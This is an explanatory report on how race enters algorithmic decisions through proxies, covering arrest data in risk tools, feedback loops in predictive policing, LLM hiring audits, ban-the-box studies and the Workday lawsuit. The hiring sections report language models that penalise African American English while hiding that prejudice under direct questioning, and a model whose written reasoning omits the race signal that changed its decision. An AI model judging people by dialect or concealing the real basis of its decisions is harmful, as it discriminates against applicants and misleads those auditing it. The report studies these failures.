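Defenders of risk tools reply that arrests for serious violence are much less distorted than arrests in general. Police can choose whom to search for drugs, but they have little discretion over arresting a suspect in a violent crime. The racial make-up of violent offenders that victims report in surveys also roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violent crimes. Partly for these reasons, recent checks of risk tools have focused on violent rearrest.

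Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this argument using about 3.5 million violent offences that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the percentage of offences that led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
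|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The distortion runs in the opposite direction from the first example. If 10% of each group committed a robbery, 3.6% of white people and 1.9% of Black people would be arrested for it, and a model of robbery arrests would rate white people as nearly twice as risky. The defenders are right that these figures give little reason to think arrests for violent crime exaggerate Black offending.

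Arrest is a poor measure of violence because the chance of arrest depends heavily on where the offence happens. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Statewide, Black offenders were less likely to be arrested because Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. A model trained on arrests from the whole state could underrate the risk of violence in Memphis. It would also underrate the risk from sex offenders everywhere, since only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest.

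Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't show which is right, and they also omit unreported crimes and count most Hispanic people as white. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining racial differences were mostly small and changed direction depending on which cases were included.

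Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A tool that predicts any new arrest therefore mixes offences whose records may be distorted in opposite directions.

### How patrols change the record

Police also use recorded crime to decide where to patrol. Place-based prediction divides a city into small boxes, estimates how much crime each will have and sends officers to those with the highest estimates. The best-known American program, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Its formula for a box's crime rate at time t is

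λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, raises the expected rate by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no term for race, and the company claimed that omitting it avoided the civil rights violations of other methods.

The formula also has no term for how many officers were present. Police record a burglary when the victim calls them, but they usually record a drug deal only if an officer discovers it. Extra patrols in one area will therefore uncover more drug crime there, the program will raise its estimate for that area, and even more officers will go there the next day.

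In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. Lum summarised the study in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Before they ran the algorithm, recorded drug arrests were 200 times as common in some areas as in others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac used health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use as simulated officers discovered more crimes.

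Critics objected that people don't necessarily use drugs where they live. HRDAG replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the feedback loop would arise even if the first records were representative.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) for a simplified city with two areas and one officer. They modelled patrols with an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

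Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If patrols should match crime, B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. If both areas start with the same number of records, B is expected to account for 52.4% of the first new records, the correct share. But those new records raise B's share of patrols. Once B has 60% of patrols, it accounts for 62.3% of new records, and at 90% it accounts for 90.8%. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so in the long run it gets every patrol. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split depends on the starting numbers and luck, and the program does not correct it toward an even split.

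Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. If these reports follow the true crime rates and have the same weight as crimes that officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in this example. That is much closer to the correct 52.4% than to 100%, so the severity of the problem depends heavily on which crimes a department includes in its data.

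Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for discovered crimes. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the program discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations with this change, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct rates. The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas, which they often do not.

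### Whether victims' reports solve the problem

Developers say that most place-based programs already rely on crimes reported by the public, such as burglary. Using these reports removes much of the feedback loop between patrols and crime data, but not the bias in who calls the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using district differences in how often people were victims of crime and how often they reported it. The program predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, even if crime there was high.

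*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. A program that uses victims' reports to assign patrols could therefore send too few to a neighbourhood that distrusts the police, while one that uses drug arrests could send too many.

A simulation of Baltimore also suggests the direction of the bias can change. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which mark places with a lot of past crime. They ran each method for 300 simulated days with different crime data and numbers of officers. PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in 87.5% of the scenarios, and in 62.5% it had the smallest gap in police presence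 between Black and white neighbourhoods. But under PredPol, patrols became more unequal between individual neighbourhoods in every scenario, which was not true of the hot-spot maps.

When Semsar and colleagues used all recorded crimes, PredPol shifted patrols towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, but when they used only aggravated assaults, it shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. Apart from Downtown, the ten neighbourhoods that most often got too many officers for their share of assaults were all Black. Choosing a serious violent crime as the target therefore did not prevent over-policing. The researchers recommend testing such systems in each city, since results from Oakland may not hold elsewhere.

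The Markup's news investigation *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol's actual predictions and found that the software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents and more Black and Latino residents. A deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, whose department had stopped using the software, called it "policing bias-by-proxy". The pattern alone doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, because crime may have been higher in those areas.

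### Results from field trials

The most detailed field evidence comes from Los Angeles. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials there and in Kent, England. Each day, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet. Whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the boxes was random. Crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

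Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, then compared arrests on the two kinds of days and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but they also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

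This trial is better evidence about what officers did than any simulation, but it only compared an algorithm with analysts, so it might have found no difference even if both sent officers to the wrong neighbourhoods. It lasted less than a year in each division and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which are less prone to feedback loops than drug crime. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches and could not tell whether the arrests were biased in both conditions. They expect worse results if police use arrests or discretionary offences as inputs.

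The benefits are also uncertain. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several authors of the 2015 paper had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 of more than 23,000 predictions from 2018 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, according to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*. The low success rate is partly because the boxes are small and crime is rare, and patrols may have deterred some crimes. But a Plainfield police captain said the department could have spent the money better elsewhere.

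### Which tools police still use

Several American cities have abandoned these programs. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), records bans in Santa Cruz in 2020 and Oakland in 2021. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reports that Los Angeles has dropped PredPol and another program, LASER, and that Chicago has ended its Strategic Subject List. Yeom and colleagues searched for proxies among the Chicago list's inputs, so they could not have detected a fault in its target.

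Predictive policing technology has continued under other names. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and sold part of its operations in 2023 to SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. Jaspreet Momi writes that SoundThinking still runs a place-based prediction tool. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, January 2026) describes how Palantir sells police a data platform, Gotham, assuring them that it can pinpoint likely crime locations, while other companies sell software that identifies possible suspects.

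At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker suggested that future predictive policing systems could avoid the unreliable data and lack of accountability of earlier ones. Another said that predictive tools should aid human judgement, not replace it. But human judgement may not protect much against a bad target. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors could overrule many of the scores but corrected only a small part of the error.

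## Hiring models

Lenders and police forces usually give their models a fixed list of facts, but hiring software increasingly reads whole documents, such as résumés, cover letters and interview transcripts. A developer can delete a column from a table, but can't easily find every phrase in a résumé that reveals an applicant's background. A language model may also link such phrases to race because of the text it learned from, even if the employer never trained it on past hiring decisions.

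### Where race shows up in an application

A name is the most obvious clue to an applicant's race. An address can also indicate race, as a district does in lending, and a college can reveal more, since most students at Morehouse College in Atlanta, for example, are Black. A career gap is more ambiguous because it may be due to time in prison, which is more common among Black men, but also to illness, study or childcare.

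The clues to race that a program can use depend on the stage of hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists several uses of language models in recruitment, including writing job descriptions, matching people to jobs, screening candidates and answering applicants' questions. A program that decides who sees an advertisement has no applications to use, so it must rely on data such as location and online behaviour, as Facebook's "ethnic affinity" system did. People who aren't shown the advertisement may never learn that the job existed. A program that ranks applicants can use their résumés, and one that scores interviews can also use how they speak.

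Some employers remove names and other personal details from résumés before screening. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how well this hides an applicant's ethnic background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. Most versions hinted at one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. All 620 listed English as the only language. The language models they tested identified the intended background 76% of the time. The models were always right when the hints were explicit, but with the subtlest hints their success rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

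The models hardly used this information when they scored job applicants. Any general difference in scores between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Similarly, the models in the X-ray studies contained information about race that barely affected their diagnoses.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, found a larger effect. It added languages, hobbies and activities to 100 anonymised résumés to make 4,000 variants, and models favoured those with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone. Chen and Xiao kept languages constant, which may partly explain the different results, though the countries, jobs and models also differed.

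### Audits that change only the name

Most audits of language models copy the résumé experiments that economists run on employers, and change only the applicant's name.

The audits of 2024 had conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises one with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names, and another in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran list others from 2023 and 2024 in which models favoured women and minorities. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models.

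Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared older and newer models on the same task. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two people in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models then had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models, with the callback rate for white names minus the rate for Black names:

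| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by more than 1.6 points, the gap an earlier field experiment had found at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Most models also favoured women over men.

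Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably first reversed the bias and later reduced it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one model in their sample dates from 2023. A preference for Black applicants is no better legally, since Title VII forbids employers to favour anyone because of race.

The September 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable differences. It included a similar yes-or-no test, in which the models shortlisted 56% of job applicants and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

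### Why the audits disagree

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement, as the table shows, but the job description matters too. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With a bare task description, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When they added the employer's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small went from a gap of 2 percentage points to one of 11 in favour of Black candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

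Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's careers page caused the models' racial preference by praising diversity, but the preference remained after they deleted those phrases. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one set of tests, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its software with one prompt, find no gap, and then use a slightly different prompt that produces one.

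The models' explanations didn't help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

The form of the question can also create a false appearance of discrimination. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés and forbade ties, the models appeared to select minority candidates only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. Most models had no preference between the résumés and tended to pick whichever came first. When the researchers allowed ties, most models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

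In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points. They nearly mistook this for a real effect, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

### Colleges and edits inside the model

Names may be the signal that companies have worked hardest to neutralise, so Karvonen and Marks also tested colleges. They removed names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

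Colleges differ in more than race, so this could reflect opinions about the colleges themselves. To find out, the researchers edited the models' internal representations. They averaged the numbers that a model computed for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction, u. For each new application, they then replaced the model's internal numbers v with

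v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the application lies along the racial direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every application to that midpoint and changes nothing else about it. The researchers made the same edit for gender.

The edit greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, although the researchers had built it from texts unrelated to colleges. That is good evidence that the models were using the colleges partly as information about race. Across the tests, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer needs access to a model's internals to make the edit, so it can't edit a model that it only uses through another company's website.

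### Judging people by dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In "I be so happy", for instance, "be" marks something that happens regularly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 language models texts in this dialect and in standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. Some of the texts were translations of each other.

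The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used the dialect.

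When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive answers. The contrast was greatest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on people's ratings of their answers. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hid the prejudice without removing it.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English, whoever writes it, could not fully explain their results. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) suggests that prestige does matter. Ten models linked both African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative words about prospective tenants. Standard Nigerian English, which has a higher status in Nigeria, sometimes did better than standard American English.

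Newer models still show the pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using names and dialect as proxies for race. The models rated people with Black names as hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white names. But they rated people who introduced themselves in African American English as hireable 30.5 points less often than people who said the same thing in standard English. All 19 models penalized the dialect, though the effect was statistically significant in only 14. Sixteen also rated its speakers as less intelligent.

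The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg wrote, and real applicants may not use the dialect in a cover letter, though it matters more for interview transcripts and social-media posts. The direction of the results is still very consistent. Törnberg's explanation is that auditors can easily spot a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, so developers have corrected that, perhaps too much, but have not corrected for less visible signals. A model that would reject many Black applicants after an interview could therefore pass an audit based only on names and hiring decisions.

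Ranking candidates may make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets that said the same thing in each dialect. The difference in ratings grew when the models saw both tweets together, as they might when comparing candidates. Telling a model which dialect it was reading increased the difference further, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues would predict. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits, but the improvement was unreliable in side-by-side comparisons.

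The causes may lie in several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that developers' filters remove much of the dialect from training data, and that reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, tend to give the dialect lower scores.

### Hiding criminal records

A conviction record predicts how employers will treat someone and correlates with race. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about convictions on application forms, where the question often comes with a box to tick, but employers can still check later. Supporters hoped these laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a record.

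In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) studied ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places adopted the laws in 2015. Each pair of applications had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, and Agan and Starr randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about criminal records, so the laws changed nothing for them. Agan and Starr used these employers to subtract changes that would have happened without the laws.

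Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants who had none. Before ban-the-box laws prohibited the question on job applications, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, white applicants received 43% more.

The employers seem to have replaced the missing information with race. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group. Employers that could see that applicants had clean records called back Black applicants at nearly the same rate as white ones. When employers could not see whether applicants had records, they treated Black applicants as more likely to have one and white applicants as less likely. Agan and Starr's 2016 working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*,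 found some evidence of both effects, with fewer callbacks for Black men without records and more for white men with them. A one-year employment gap or an equivalency certificate in place of a high school diploma might also have suggested a record, but neither had a significant effect on callbacks.

The 2016 version also contains enough figures for a rough check on whether accurate beliefs could explain the result. It cites an estimate that 25% of Black people and 6% of other people in the United States have a felony conviction. At employers that asked, 13.6% of applicants without a conviction and 8.4% of those with one got a callback. If employers who couldn't see records adjusted for these shares, the callback rates would be

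Black applicants: 0.75 × 13.6 + 0.25 × 8.4 = 12.3%

white applicants: 0.94 × 13.6 + 0.06 × 8.4 = 13.3%

White applicants would then get 8% more callbacks for this reason. Combined with the existing 7% gap, that makes about 16%, far less than 43%. The calculation is crude, because conviction rates are higher for men and an employer might reject a whole group instead of adjusting in proportion. But it supports Agan and Starr's view that employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race.

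The evidence on how ban-the-box laws affect employment, as opposed to callbacks, is mixed. Doleac and Hansen found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%, according to Econofact. A Census Bureau working paper, *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that research had coded the laws. After the corrections, the result held in one national survey but was no longer significant in a second, much larger one. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) found no systematic link between the laws and employment among less educated men of any racial group.

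### When removing a variable helps

Bans on credit checks by employers raise the same problem. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2017), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, found that the bans helped the people they were meant to help. Unemployed people who had struggled to meet their expenses became 25% more likely to find a job, though the effect on minorities overall was not significant. But Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 3 percentage points and raised Black new hires' rate of involuntary job loss by 4 points.

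Bartik and Nelson's general rule is that removing information harms the groups for whom it was most precise relative to the information that remains. They estimate that the errors in other screening methods, such as interviews, have a standard deviation about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones.

An example shows why that matters. Let the variance of applicants' ability be 1, let N be the variance of the errors in an interview, and let M be the variance of the errors in a credit report. The share of the differences in ability that an employer can detect is

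1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 1/N + 1/M)

Suppose M is 1 for everyone and N is 1 for white applicants. For Black applicants, N is then 1.6², or 2.56. With both sources, the employer can detect 67% of the differences among white applicants and 58% among Black applicants. Without the credit report, the 1/M term disappears and the shares fall to 50% and 28%. Able Black applicants then find it much harder to stand out, which hurts them if the employer hires only applicants who stand out.

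Employers barred from checking credit may also look for substitutes. Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employers asked for more education and experience in job advertisements after the bans. These requirements correlate with race too, and Black workers did relatively worse overall.

Removing a proxy is therefore most likely to help when it has little to do with the job, or when the remaining information is about as reliable for the group the change is meant to help as for other applicants. It also helps if the decision-maker can't see race, whereas employers in the ban-the-box experiment could read applicants' names. Software that never receives a name can't use it, but Chen and Xiao's results suggest that hiding the name may not hide the applicant's background. A scoring model that loses a useful feature will shift weight to whatever correlates with it, as the omitted-variable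 formula implies. Developers can check for this by retraining the model without the feature and comparing whom each version selects.

Removing information can also help some members of a group at the expense of others. A ban on asking about convictions may help Black men who have one and hurt those who don't, so the average for Black applicants hides two opposite effects. Agan and Starr advise lawmakers to combine such bans with better enforcement of discrimination law or with tax credits for hiring people who have records.

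### The lawsuit against Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued it in California in 2023, and others have joined the case. They allege that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

The dispute concerns three tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for new openings.

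In an earlier ruling, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the allegation that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let older applicants pursue their age claim together.

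In the main ruling of 2026, on June 22, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to continue because the plaintiffs say that Workday runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also refused to dismiss an allegation that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so she did not find that the software does this. Duane Morris, a law firm, notes that Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs were not allowed to add the proxy allegations, and had not disputed that they were legally sufficient.

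In the same ruling, the court dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. The claim on behalf of Black applicants remains. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, it is a disparate impact claim under Title VII, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. They do have to show that a particular practice caused Black applicants to do worse, which one person's rejections can't establish.

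Data for testing hiring tools for bias are hard to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the results of its own bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which Workday doesn't control. Workday must still produce the demographic reports it files about its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools.

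In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age claim, Law360 reports. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent Black applicants and other groups nationwide. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for a hearing. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

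Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. It opposes a class action, arguing that two different companies built the tools, each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and employers make the hiring decisions. If the judge agrees, applicants might have to prove their cases employer by employer, which few could afford. Even if she rejects the argument, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the tools lowered Black applicants' chances.

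### The case for job-related criteria

Even then, applicants could still lose, because Title VII allows job-related practices that are consistent with business necessity. Duke Power had not shown this in *Griggs*. If an employer does show it, applicants must identify a less discriminatory alternative to win, as under the old test for credit.

Employers' best argument is that a criterion that really identifies good workers is lawful even if it correlates with race. A hospital that requires nurses to hold a licence can keep the requirement even if licences are unevenly distributed among racial groups. The ban-the-box experiment gives a practical reason to allow such criteria, since employers that lost information about individuals relied more on race. Relying on race is illegal even if the employer's beliefs about the groups are accurate. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to sex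 in 1978, when it ruled that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions even though women live longer on average.

The argument depends on validation, which means checking that people who meet the criterion do the job better. A general link between the criterion and job performance isn't always enough. For convictions, the 2016 working paper quotes guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, that employers must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. A fraud conviction may be relevant to an accountant's job but not to a gardener's.

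Validating a hiring model against managers' ratings can also repeat the problem with arrests and health costs if the ratings are unfair to Black employees. Dialect is another difficult case because an employer can reasonably test a copy editor's command of standard English but would struggle to justify the same test for a warehouse job. A language model that rates an applicant as less intelligent because of dialect has not measured anything that either job requires.
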